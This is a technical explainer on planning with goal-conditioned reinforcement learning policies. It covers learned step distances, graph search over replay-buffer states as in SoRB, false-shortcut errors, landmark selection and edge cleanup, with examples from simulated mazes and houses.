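# Planning with learned distances and subgoals on top of goal-conditioned policies

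## What are goal-conditioned policies and learned distances?

A goal-conditioned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that takes the current state and a goal state and outputs an action. The same policy can steer a robot to different places when given different goals. Researchers train these policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) uses a reward signal to improve its behaviour. They test them mostly on simulated mazes and robot arms.

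A goal-conditioned policy that reaches goals ten steps away often fails at a hundred, but it can cover the hundred steps without further training if a planner gives it intermediate goals along the way. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) demonstrated this with a point moving around two small floor plans. Alone, the policy reached only nearby goals. With waypoints, which a graph search picked from states the agent had already visited, it reached goals more than 100 steps away with little drop in its success rate. In a similar test in simulated houses not used in training, the policy alone almost never reached goals 20 steps away, but with waypoints it reached them 40% of the time.

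The puzzle matters to people who define an optimiser as a retargetable search process, meaning one that pursues a different goal when only its goal input changes. A goal-conditioned policy has the goal input but no visible search. A planner on top of the policy adds a search whose steps anyone can read.

### Policies, values and goals

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, such as a walking robot's position, joint angles and velocities. At each step the agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A *value function* V(s) estimates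 the return the agent can expect from state s.

All of this assumes one fixed task. The goal-conditioned version adds the goal g as an input. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), and the value function V(s, g) measures how quickly or how reliably the agent can get from s to g. The goal can be a complete state or just a condition on the state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the state is a point in the plane and the goal specifies only its x coordinate.

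The idea is much older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG-learning for tasks in which the goal keeps changing. A companion paper by Kaelbling, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, spells out the mechanics, with a delivery robot as the motivating case. DG-learning has no reward function. It keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and goal, and the entry estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach g if it starts in s with action a and acts optimally afterwards:

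DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all such s′. Each entry is one step for the current move plus the average distance remaining from the next state, except that it is zero when s already equals g. To act, the agent picks the action with the smallest entry. So the first goal-conditioned value functions were already distances, and the conversion formulas below recover the distances that Kaelbling stored directly.

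The table's size is a problem because it grows with the square of the number of states. A grid of 10,000 squares with four possible moves needs 400 million entries. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a single function approximator, such as a neural network, so that what it learned about one goal could carry over to similar goals. In one experiment, they trained the function only on goals in three rooms of a four-room grid, and it still produced usable values for goals in the fourth. This worked partly because the agent had already encountered the fourth room's squares as states, and the function used the same features for states and goals.

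### Learning from missed goals

An untrained policy almost never reaches a distant goal, so a reward that depends only on success gives it almost nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. At 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, and random flipping will not find the right one. A standard deep Q-network, a common value-learning method, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

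Their remedy was *hindsight relabelling*. If the agent tries to reach g but ends in some other state, the episode is still a good example of how to reach that state. The algorithm therefore stores each transition in the replay buffer (the store of past experience) twice, once with the original goal and once with the final state as the goal, and recomputes the reward to match. This is valid because the goal influences which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them. It requires an off-policy learning method, one that can learn from actions the agent took for some other purpose. With relabelling, the same network solved strings of up to 50 bits. Kaelbling had used a similar method. After every move, DG-learning could update the entries for all goals, not just the one the agent was pursuing. When it did so, it needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning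 did.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained *online*, with the agent gathering new experience as it learned. Much of the later work on planning is *offline*, meaning the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories without interacting with the environment. Relabelling suits this setting well, since any later state in a recording can serve as a goal and nobody has to supply rewards by hand. But Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *HIQL* that an offline agent that overrates an action can't correct the error by trying the action and seeing the result, as an online agent eventually would. Offline learning also depends heavily on *stitching*, which means reaching a goal by joining parts of different recorded trajectories, because there may be no single recording that runs from the start to the goal.

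### From values to distances

A planner needs distances in steps, but a trained value function gives discounted returns. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert these returns into distances under the two usual reward conventions. The conversion assumes that actions have predictable outcomes, and d is the number of steps in the shortest route from s to g.

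Under the first convention the agent receives 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other time. The only reward lies d steps ahead, so discounting shrinks it to

V = γ^d, and therefore d = log_γ V.

Under the second convention the agent receives −1 at each step until it arrives. The value is then a geometric sum:

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ).

Multiplying by (1 − γ) and adding 1 leaves γ^d on its own, which gives

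d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V).

Without discounting, the second convention reduces to V = −d, which Eysenbach and colleagues used. An unreachable goal then has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. Discounting prevents this by setting a lower bound on the values, which is −100 when γ = 0.99.

The learned distance is a *temporal distance*, a count of the steps from one state to another, and it can differ greatly from distance in space. Two points on either side of a wall may be centimetres apart but take hundreds of steps to travel between. Training with relabelled goals doesn't require measuring spatial distance either. Opryshko and colleagues show that the algorithm only has to check whether the current state is the one it picked as the goal, and the values then converge to the number of steps between states along the trajectories in the data.

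The floor has a drawback, because discounting compresses the values of all distant goals into a small part of the value range. For example, suppose that γ = 0.99 under the first convention and the network's output is too high by 0.001 everywhere.

| True distance (steps) | Correct value | Value with error | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90438 | 0.90538 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.36603 | 0.36703 | 99.7 |
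| 500 | 0.00657 | 0.00757 | 486 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00104 | 683 |

An error too small to notice at ten steps shortens the estimated distance by almost a third at 1,000 steps. An error of the same size in the other direction makes the value at 1,000 steps negative, so it has no logarithm. On the second convention's scale of 0 to −100, an error of 0.1 has exactly the same effect. To handle these edge cases, Opryshko and colleagues clip the network's output for values on the second convention, keeping it at least 0.001 away from either end of the range. At γ = 0.99, this limits distance estimates to about 1,146 steps, however far away the goal is.

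Discounting is only part of the story, though. Park, Ghosh and colleagues work through a case that has none. An agent on a line can move one unit left or right, the goal lies T steps to the right, and the true value is simply minus the distance. Now add random error in proportion to the value, with standard deviation σ; they did observe in their experiments that errors tend to grow with distance. The agent compares the estimated values of its two neighbouring squares and moves to the better one. It goes the wrong way with probability

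Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With errors of 10% (σ = 0.1), the agent errs about 8% of the time at ten steps and about 44% of the time at a hundred, which is close to tossing a coin. The two neighbours differ by two steps whatever the distance to the goal, while the error in each estimate keeps growing. A wrong move far from the goal also costs little, because the agent can take it back on the next step, so the correct values of good and bad actions really are close together.

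This explains much of the puzzle, and the measurements fit. Opryshko and colleagues chose goals n steps along an expert's route through a large maze and gave several trained policies 1.5n steps to reach each one. Success fell as n rose, even though the policies had proportionally more time. A lack of distant goals in training doesn't explain the drop, because all the learning algorithms they tested trained on such goals. Two of them drew 30% of their goals at random from the whole dataset, and another drew all of its goals that way.

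### Detours and one-way streets

Correct shortest distances obey the *triangle inequality*, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), because the shortest route from a to c cannot be longer than a route through b. They need not be symmetric. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car on a hill, where gravity makes one direction much easier than the other. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric is called a *quasimetric*, and some networks have this structure built in.

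Wang and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only optimal values. The number of steps an imperfect policy actually takes may violate the inequality, as in the puzzle at the start. There, the policy gets from a to b in 50 steps and from b to c in another 50, but it never reaches c when sent there directly from a. A planner can help only where there are gaps like this one, because no waypoint can improve on a policy that already takes the shortest route.

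Learned distances can also violate the triangle inequality, and the size of the violation depends on range. Opryshko and colleagues sampled a million triples of states from anywhere in the data and a million in which all three states were close together by the network's own estimate. For two of the three algorithms they checked, the average violation was 575 to 588 steps in the first group and 1.2 to 3.1 steps in the second. The third algorithm, which has a quasimetric network, showed almost no violations in either group. Violations were more common at short range (8 to 13% of triples, against 0.2 to 5.6%), but an inconsistency of one to three steps will hardly mislead a route planner. Distances that satisfy the triangle inequality can still be wrong, since halving every true distance would preserve it.

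### The OGBench tasks

Most recent experiments on planning with offline goal-conditioned policies use the same set of simulated tasks, *OGBench*. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built it because earlier work often tested a policy meant for many goals on only one. Each task has a fixed dataset and five start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate over the five pairs. The goal is always a complete state, such as a full set of joint angles and positions, or an image in the versions where the agent sees only pixels.

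Most of the evidence about planning comes from the maze tasks. These vary in body, layout and dataset, and their names give the three in that order, as in *antmaze-giant-stitch*.

- The body is a point that slides around the plane, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints to control, or a humanoid with 21.
- The layout is medium, large, giant or teleport. The giant maze is twice the size of the large one, and its longest routes take the humanoid up to 3,000 steps. The teleport maze is as big as the large one and has holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of them a dead end.
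- The dataset is navigate, stitch or explore. In navigate, a noisy expert travels between random goals all over the maze. Stitch has only short trips of at most four maze cells, so a full route may mean joining as many as eight of them. Explore records a body that lurches off in a new random direction every ten steps.

In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm rearranges up to four cubes, operates a drawer and a window that have button locks, or solves a physical version of the Lights Out puzzle, in which pressing a button also toggles its neighbours. With 24 buttons, the largest puzzle has almost 17 million configurations, and some of its goals take more than 20 presses. The data come from scripts that handle the objects at random. The difficulty in these tasks comes more from the order of operations and from combinations that the data may not contain than from the length of a route.

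Park and colleagues published baseline scores with the benchmark, and the ant's results show how fast success falls as the maze grows. Three of these baselines also appear in later planning experiments. GCIQL trains a single flat policy, QRL uses a quasimetric network, and HIQL learns an upper level that proposes subgoals to a lower one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Medium, navigate | Large, navigate | Giant, navigate | Medium, stitch | Large, stitch | Giant, stitch |
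|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | 71 | 34 | 0 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| QRL | 88 | 75 | 14 | 59 | 18 | 0 |
| HIQL | 96 | 91 | 65 | 94 | 67 | 2 |

Using subgoals, HIQL got the same ant through the giant maze in about two-thirds of attempts when the recordings included long journeys, but almost never when they contained only short ones.

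## How does graph search over past observations produce a plan?

A planner can use observations from the agent's replay buffer as subgoals. The agent has visited each of these states, so the planner will never propose an impossible one, such as a point inside a wall. The planner must also determine which observations are close enough together for the policy to travel between them. Search on the Replay Buffer (SoRB) uses the goal-conditioned value function to do this.

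### Navigating from a recording

SoRB's closest predecessor did not use a value function. Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018), in *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, built a system that navigates simulated mazes based on the video game Doom. For each new maze, the system receives a recording of about five minutes of a person wandering around, without the person's actions or position. It then receives an image of a place in the maze and has to get there from a new starting point.

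Frames of the recording become the nodes of a graph. Edges connect consecutive frames, as well as frames from different times that appear to show the same place, for instance because the person came back to a junction. A *retrieval network* identifies these matches. It learned from random walks in a training maze to distinguish pairs of images at most 20 steps apart from pairs at least 100 steps apart.

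To navigate, the system matches its current view and the goal image to nodes and finds the shortest path between those nodes. It then picks the farthest node on the path that the retrieval network still rates as reachable with high confidence. Another network, also trained on random walks, chooses actions to reach that node, and the process repeats.

Much of the system's success depends on the edges between revisited places. In one maze, they cut the average shortest path to the goal from 990 steps to 155. When Savinov and colleagues removed them, success rates in three mazes fell from 98–100% to 50–85%. The full system reached its goal in every trial in seven test mazes, while the best of the other methods succeeded in 33.9% of trials. But the other methods used different networks and different training, and the best of them never received the goal image, so this gap doesn't isolate the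 effect of search. That requires running the same policy with and without search, as the SoRB experiments did.

### From the buffer to an action

SoRB predicts a number of steps where the retrieval network makes a yes-or-no judgement. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the value function without discounting, so the predicted distance is −V. The method then plans using the trained policy and value function.

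1. Take a set of observations from the replay buffer as nodes. The training buffer held 100,000 observations, but most of the searches used only 1,000.
2. Predict the distance from every node to every other node. Wherever the prediction is below a cap, called MAXDIST, draw an edge of that length. Edges are directed, so a drop that the agent can go down but not up gets an edge one way only.
3. Add the current state and the goal to the graph temporarily, with edges that follow the same rule.
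4. Find the shortest path from the current state to the goal.
5. Give the policy the first waypoint on the path as its goal. If the final goal is within the cap and no farther away than that waypoint, give the policy the final goal instead.
6. Take one action and search again from the new state.

If the graph contains no path, the policy heads directly for the final goal, as it would without a planner.

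Step 4 uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the start. For each node, it stores the length of the shortest route found so far. In each round, it picks the unfinished node with the smallest stored length, marks it as finished, and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any of its neighbours. No edge has a negative length, so the route to a finished node can't be shortened later. Once the goal is finished, the algorithm traces the route back to the start.

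The published version of step 5 also contains an extra test, which sends the policy to the waypoint whenever the final goal lies beyond the cap. In a review posted by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer asked why comparing the two distances wasn't enough. It is enough if every edge is capped, because the first waypoint is then always within the cap and therefore closer than a goal beyond the cap. The extra test matters only if an implementation leaves the edges from the current state uncapped.

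Starting from scratch at every step would be slow, because 1,000 nodes make almost a million ordered pairs and each one needs a prediction from the network. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore predicted all the pairwise distances only periodically. They then ran the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which computes the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes at once, and stored the resulting lengths in a table D. For a new state s and goal g, the length of the shortest route is

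min( d(s, g), min over u, v of [ d(s, u) + D(u, v) + d(v, g) ] ),

where u is the first waypoint and v the last. For n nodes, the table takes n² network predictions and a number of additions that grows with n³. Each later decision needs only about 2n predictions, for the distances from s to every node and from every node to g.

For 1,000 observations, an eight-core desktop took 65 seconds to predict all the pairwise distances and 0.029 seconds to find a shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that a large buffer would require too much computation. At the same speed, predicting the pairwise distances for all 100,000 training observations would indeed take more than a week. However, the search may not need that many observations. When Eysenbach and colleagues cut the number of nodes from 1,000 to 100, they saw no discernible drop in success, at least in the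 small environments they used.

### A worked example

Suppose that the buffer holds three observations, A, B and C, and that the shortest route from the start S to the goal G passes through all of them:

S → A (8 steps) → B (9 steps) → C (7 steps) → G (8 steps), 32 steps in total.

The value function predicts these four distances correctly, but it also predicts that G is only 20 steps from S. Without a cap, the search compares 20 with 32 and returns the direct edge. The policy then heads straight for G, just as it would with no planner.

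Correcting the estimate would not solve this problem. At the true distance of 32 steps, the direct edge is as long as the route through A, B and C, so the search would not favor the waypoints. By the triangle inequality, no chain of correct distances can be shorter than the direct edge. Eysenbach and colleagues justify the cap by noting that going directly is always a shortest path in theory, but in practice the policy fails to reach distant goals directly. The length of an edge measures how long the trip should take, not the chance that the policy fails on the way. The cap accounts for that chance crudely, by treating every trip below a certain length as safe and every longer one as impossible.

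A cap of 10 removes the direct edge and the edges that skip a waypoint, such as A → C, which is 16 steps long. Only the four short edges remain, and Dijkstra's running totals are 8 at A, 17 at B, 24 at C and 32 at G. The policy receives A as its first goal, which is 8 steps away, a distance the policy can handle.

Even in this example, planning is sensitive to the cap. A cap of 9 or less removes A → B and leaves no route, so the agent falls back on the unaided policy. A cap above 20 lets the wrong direct edge back in. In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, success also fell when the cap was too small or too large. They usually set it to three steps.

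Suppose the value function also predicts a distance of 3 from A to C, when the true distance is 16. Perhaps the two places look alike, or lie on opposite sides of a thin wall. The cap does not remove this edge, because 3 is below 10. The running totals become 8 at A, 11 at C and 19 at G, and the search returns S → A → C → G as a 19-step route. The policy reaches A and then receives C as its next goal, which is 16 steps away instead of 3. If there is a wall between them, the policy may walk into it until time runs out.

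A *false shortcut*, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a "wormhole", is an edge between two nodes that are wrongly predicted to be close. Shortest-path search is especially vulnerable to these errors because it picks the route with the smallest total distance from a huge number of candidates. If a predicted distance is too long, the search can usually find a way around that edge, but if it is far too short, the search will tend to choose routes that use it. A graph with 1,000 nodes has about a million ordered pairs, so even if only one pair in 10,000 is wrongly predicted to be close, the graph contains about 100 false shortcuts.

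SoRB addresses this problem with an *ensemble* of value networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. Their predictions should be similar for pairs of states that training covered well, and differ where the networks are extrapolating. Suppose three networks predict 3, 15 and 17 steps from A to C. The maximum is 17 and the mean is about 11.7. Both exceed the cap of 10, so either rule removes the edge, and the search returns the 32-step route again.

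Taking the maximum removes more false shortcuts than taking the mean. Had the networks predicted 3, 13 and 13, the mean of 9.7 would have kept the edge, while the maximum of 13 would have removed it. But the maximum also removes more good edges. If the predictions for A → B were 8, 8 and 11, the maximum of 11 would cut the only route to the goal, while the mean of 9 would keep it. In the experiments, choosing the maximum or the mean made little difference. Keeping the networks separate mattered more. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the networks share their image-processing layers to save time, the predictions became highly correlated and the false shortcuts returned.

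### Learning distances in bins

Because SoRB doesn't use discounting to keep values finite, it needs another way to represent unreachable goals. Eysenbach and colleagues found that networks with outputs clipped to a fixed range were hard to train, so they used distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) had developed for general rewards in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. A distributional network predicts the probabilities of different returns, rather than just their average as an ordinary value network does.

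The network predicts distance by assigning a probability to each of several bins, where each bin stands for a number of steps. The last bin covers every distance from some number upwards, including infinity, so the network can give the correct answer for an unreachable goal by putting all of the probability in that bin.

The learning rule is just as simple. If the agent is already at the goal, the target puts all the probability in the bin for zero steps. Otherwise the agent has one more step to go than it will have from the next state, so the target is the next state's prediction moved along by one bin. Any probability that would fall off the end stays in the last bin. With four bins, for 0, 1, 2 and at least 3 steps, an example looks like this:

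| | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the next state | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target for the current state | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Training moves the network's prediction closer to the target. The rule applies Kaelbling's equation to a whole distribution instead of a single table entry.

The catch-all bin groups all very distant goals together. This doesn't harm the search, because edges above the cap are useless to it whether their true length is 50 steps or infinite. The bins therefore only have to extend past the cap.

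SoRB computes each edge's length by averaging each network's distribution and then combining the averages across the ensemble. This discards the spread of each distribution, which can be useful. If a network assigns equal probability to 1 step and 15 steps, the average is 8, so the edge stays under a cap of 10 despite an even chance that it is a false shortcut. Eysenbach and colleagues tried a more pessimistic way of combining the full distributions, but it worked poorly.

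Robot learning methods still use both step-count values and bins. The value function in *π∗0.6* (2025) predicts the negative of the number of steps left until a robot completes its task, and the one in *Value as Memory* (2026) predicts task progress as a distribution over evenly spaced bins.

### Tests in a familiar house

The main experiments used simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. The agent sees a panorama made of four small images, either in colour or as depth readings, and moves north, south, east or west. It receives the goal as a panorama too. A trial succeeds if the agent gets within a metre of the goal in 100 steps.

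Eysenbach and colleagues placed 80% of the training goals within four steps of the start because this made the policy without search work better. They tested goals from 2 to 20 steps away, with 30 start-goal pairs at each distance and five training runs. With search, the agent succeeded about 90% of the time across the whole range. Every other method, including the same type of distributional policy without search, got rapidly worse as the distance grew. Results in a second house were nearly identical.

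Savinov and colleagues' method came second. It also searches a graph, so the difference must come from something else. Eysenbach and colleagues checked two possibilities. One was the short-range policy. Without search, Savinov and colleagues' policy performed better than SoRB's, but using it in SoRB did not change the success rate. Both policies were evidently good enough to cover the short distances between waypoints.

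The other possible explanation was the distances. Eysenbach and colleagues ranked pairs of states by predicted distance and checked how well the ranking separated goals the policy could reach from those it couldn't. SoRB scored 22% higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of this separation. This is probably because the retrieval network learns from random walks, so its distances reflect how long a random agent would take to get from one state to another. Such an agent may take a very long time to get through a doorway that a competent policy crosses in three steps.

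Eysenbach and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. With a single value network in place of the ensemble, success on goals at least ten steps away was 10 to 20% lower. The drop fits the ensemble's purpose, since a longer route has more opportunities for a false shortcut, but it is modest for a component they call crucial on images. Removing distributional learning hurt far more. The agent did worse than one that moved at random, so planning with bad distances can be worse than not planning at all.

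A failed experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues helps to explain why a value function can be good enough for search and still produce a poor long-range policy. They tried to feed the search results back into training by using the length of the searched route as the target whenever it was shorter than the network's prediction. This slowed learning and sometimes prevented it from converging. They hypothesized that the policy depends on the difference between the values of two actions, while the correction improved only the values themselves and may have made the differences less accurate. A planner uses estimates such as B being about 9 steps from A, and never has to work out which of two neighbouring squares is one step closer to a goal on the far side of the house.

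### Moving to unseen houses

The graph is separate from the networks, so an agent can change the graph without retraining them. To test this, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a policy and its distance function on 100 houses, then used both unchanged in 22 held-out houses. In each held-out house, they built a new graph whose nodes were 1,000 observations collected by random movement.

| Distance to goal | Policy alone | Policy with search |
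|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | under 20% | almost 80% |
| 20 steps | near 0% | 40% |

Three training runs gave almost indistinguishable results, and colour and depth images worked equally well.

This result is strong evidence that short-range skills and distances carry over to new places better than long-range ones do. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of search itself, because the two agents did not have the same information. The agent with search had 1,000 observations of the new house, which the policy alone had no way to use. The planner turns these unordered observations into a kind of map, which would give an agent an advantage over an equally capable one without it.

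The drop from 80% to 40% is also steeper than compounding independent failures would produce. If a 20-step trip were two independent 10-step trips, each with an 80% chance of success, 64% of attempts would succeed. One plausible explanation is that the distance function makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images, and a longer search is more likely to encounter such a mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

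### Where the method broke

These experiments tested only navigation, which the conference reviewers noted as a limitation, and the walls were fairly easy to plan around. *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (Emmons, Jain and colleagues, 2020) made the walls thinner in one of the simple point mazes. Two points on either side of a wall then had almost the same coordinates, so the value networks predicted short distances through it. SoRB succeeded only 28% of the time, even with an ensemble of three networks and after 400,000 steps of testing edges and deleting those the agent failed to cross.

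*ViNG* (Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite failure on real data. It compared several methods that learned from 40 hours of earlier recordings to drive a wheeled robot outdoors to places shown in photographs. An offline version of SoRB did well on nearby goals, but for distant ones its graph often contained no path because it was split into many disconnected pieces. Shah and colleagues suspect this happened because value functions are difficult to learn from fixed recordings. In a simulator, where SoRB could gather its own experience, it did about as well as ViNG, but it used 200 hours of fresh data, compared with ViNG's 40 hours of recordings.

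A fixed cap on edge length can't solve both problems, because lowering it removes false shortcuts but breaks the graph into more pieces. Opryshko and colleagues later avoided this trade-off by steeply penalising long edges instead of deleting them. With that change, even ordinary value functions, without bins or ensembles, could support the search. False shortcuts with short estimated lengths are harder to deal with, because neither a cap nor a penalty on length affects them. Emmons and colleagues point out that the number of possible errors grows with the square of the number of nodes, and that a single bad edge can ruin a plan.

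## Which states should the graph contain, and how are false shortcuts removed?

Using every stored state as a node makes a graph slow to build and more likely to contain false shortcuts. In one of the Doom mazes, Emmons and colleagues saved 20,100 images from an agent moving at random. A graph of all these images had 1.7 million edges and took hours to build. A graph of a random tenth of the images had 18,921 edges, about a hundredth as many, which left far fewer chances for a false shortcut.

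However, randomly thinning the graph lowered the share of goals the agent reached from 55% to 39%. Emmons and colleagues note that random sampling is as likely to drop a rarely visited bottleneck as a state in a busy area. If the agent passed through a doorway only once, dropping that image may split the graph in two.

### Spreading the landmarks out

One remedy is to choose landmarks that are far apart. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (Huang, Liu and Su, 2019) draws a large random set of states from the replay buffer and applies *farthest-point sampling*. The algorithm starts with one state and repeatedly adds the state farthest from all the landmarks chosen so far. The starting room gets only a few landmarks even if the agent has crossed it many times, and a corridor the agent visited once can still get one. The planner then connects landmarks whose predicted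 distance is below a cap and finds the shortest path.

During training, the agent chooses new landmarks at the start of every episode, so they also affect what it explores. Farthest-point sampling tends to pick states at the edge of the explored area, and an agent that travels there will often find something new. In a maze where a simulated ant always started from the same place, the agent succeeded far more often with farthest-point sampling than with uniform sampling, and the landmarks gradually spread towards the goal.

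Huang and colleagues also compared their planner with HIRO, a method that learns to propose subgoals. In a larger ant maze, with a reward only at the goal, the planner succeeded in half its attempts after 2 million steps and HIRO in none. But HIRO doesn't relabel missed goals, which puts it at a severe disadvantage when rewards are this rare. With a reward at every step, the final scores were much closer, at 90% for the planner and 80% for HIRO, although the planner learned faster.

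A weakness of farthest-point sampling is that it favours outliers. A state may appear far from all the others because it is at the end of a corridor, but also because the robot has fallen over or the value function's estimate is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sampled landmarks can't represent the visited states well when the states vary in very many ways.

In *World Model as a Graph*, Zhang, Yang and Stadie (2020) learn the landmarks instead of picking them from the buffer. They train an autoencoder, which compresses each goal into a short vector and then reconstructs the goal from it. The training also pushes the squared distance between two vectors towards the predicted number of steps between their goals, averaged over both directions, so goals that are easy to travel between end up close together. They cluster these vectors and decode each cluster's centre into a goal, which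 becomes a node. The edges use separate step predictions for each direction, so the graph can still represent a one-way drop.

Learning the landmarks produced a much smaller graph. In a hard ant maze, Zhang and colleagues used 50 landmarks, compared with 400 for Huang and colleagues' method and tens of thousands for SoRB. The agent trained on 200-step episodes and then had 500 steps to cross the whole maze. Only the method with learned landmarks did this consistently. However, a decoded landmark, unlike a stored observation, may be a state the agent can't reach, such as a point inside a wall.

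### Merging interchangeable states

Emmons and colleagues keep real observations but remove the redundant ones. Their test, *two-way consistency*, treats two states as redundant if they are interchangeable both as starting points and as goals. For a threshold τ, states s₁ and s₂ must satisfy

max over w of |d(s₁, w) − d(s₂, w)| ≤ τ and

max over u of |d(u, s₁) − d(u, s₂)| ≤ τ,

where w is any waypoint the agent might go to next and u is any state it might come from.

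Both conditions are necessary. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two similar images of a bottle on a table, one where it stands safely and one where it is about to fall. The agent can move the bottle back to the middle of the table only from the first state, so the outgoing distances differ and the graph keeps both images. Incoming distances matter for a state such as being on a high ledge. An agent on the ledge can step down and go wherever an agent on the ground can, but an agent on the ground may be unable to reach the ledge.

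Finding the smallest set of states that covers the whole buffer is NP-hard, so the algorithm makes a single pass through the buffer and keeps a state only if it isn't interchangeable with one already in the graph. For images, it first runs a faster visual similarity check and applies the two-way test only to pairs that pass. It then adds edges shorter than a set maximum and limits each node to its few nearest successors, so the number of edges grows only linearly with the number of nodes.

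Merging can lengthen a path, but Emmons and colleagues prove a bound on how much. Suppose that the shortest path in the full graph is s₁ → s₂ → … → sₖ₊₁, with k edges, and that the start and the goal both remain after merging. Replace every removed state sⱼ on the path with a remaining state s′ⱼ that is interchangeable with it, and let s′ⱼ = sⱼ for the others. Then, for each edge,

d(s′ⱼ, s′ⱼ₊₁) ≤ d(s′ⱼ, sⱼ₊₁) + τ ≤ d(sⱼ, sⱼ₊₁) + 2τ.

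The first inequality holds because sⱼ₊₁ and s′ⱼ₊₁ are interchangeable as goals, and the second because sⱼ and s′ⱼ are interchangeable as starting points. Over k edges, the new path is therefore at most 2kτ longer than the old one. The shortest path in the merged graph can't be longer than this new path, so the same bound applies. The proof doesn't require the learned distances to satisfy the triangle inequality. If each distance is also wrong by at most ε, the planned length is within kε + 2kτ of the true length of the original path.

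This guarantee is weak in practice. In the point maze, Emmons and colleagues set τ to 5 and the cap on edge length to 10. The bound allows 10 extra steps per edge, which is enough to double the length of a path made of the longest permitted edges. The proof also assumes that the merged graph contains all the replacement edges. But a replacement for a 10-step edge could be 20 steps long, and the algorithm would delete it. The bound therefore doesn't cover the graph that the agent uses. It also doesn't help with false shortcuts, because if the value function predicts 3 steps for a journey that takes 200, ε is at least 197.

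### Testing edges by trying them

Emmons and colleagues removed the remaining false shortcuts by letting the agent practise, a step they call *cleanup*. The agent receives a random goal, plans a route and tries to follow it. If it fails to get from one waypoint to the next, it deletes that edge and plans again. They measured the effect of cleanup with five ways of choosing the nodes, in a simulated maze that the agent sees through a camera.

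| How the nodes were chosen | Success before cleanup | Success after 1 million steps of cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| Visual similarity only | 31.8% | 77.0% |
| Incoming distances only | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Outgoing distances only | 28.7% | 86.8% |
| Two-way consistency | 38.2% | 92.9% |

Two-way consistency beat random sampling by 7 percentage points before cleanup and by 28 points afterwards. This may be because deleting a false shortcut helps only if the graph also contains a real route, and a random sample is more likely to lack one.

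A small graph also takes fewer steps to clean up. At ten steps per attempt, trying every edge once in the full graph of the Doom maze would take about 17 million steps, compared with about 190,000 for the random sample. In the thin-walled point maze, SoRB reached only 28% after 400,000 steps of cleanup, while the merged graph reached 100% after the same number.

The gains in the Doom maze were smaller. The merged graph did about as well as the full graph (55%) after 54,000 steps of cleanup and reached 61% after 114,000. It succeeded only 26% of the time on the most distant goals. Emmons and colleagues attribute most of the errors to walls that look identical but are far apart.

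Trying an edge directly tests whether the policy can get from one state to the other, which is what the plan depends on. But a single unlucky failure is enough to delete a good edge.

Zhang and colleagues handle failures by changing how the agent replans, and they leave false shortcuts in the graph. The agent pursues a landmark for as many steps as the predicted distance, then plans again with that landmark excluded from the next choice. This stops it from switching back and forth between subgoals or walking into the same wall indefinitely. It performed much better than a version that recomputed the shortest path at every step, so the small set of landmarks was not the only reason the method succeeded. However, the agent excludes only the most recent landmark, and its performance remained very sensitive to the cap on edge length.

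### Working from a dataset alone

An offline agent can't try an edge to see whether it works, so *Value Memory Graph* (Zhu, Li and Elhoseiny, 2022) creates edges only from transitions in the dataset. It first trains an encoder to place consecutive states close together and push unrelated states apart. It then goes through the dataset and makes a state a new node if that state is farther than a fixed radius from every existing node. All other states belong to a nearby node. An edge leads from node A to node B only if the dataset contains a transition from a state in A to a state in B.

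This rules out edges based only on a mistaken distance prediction, but merging can still create a false route. If one recording enters node B on the left side of a thin wall and another leaves B on the right side, the graph will contain a path through the wall, even though every edge comes from a real step. Merging also makes stitching possible, and joining two recordings this way is useful whenever the agent can move between the two states inside B.

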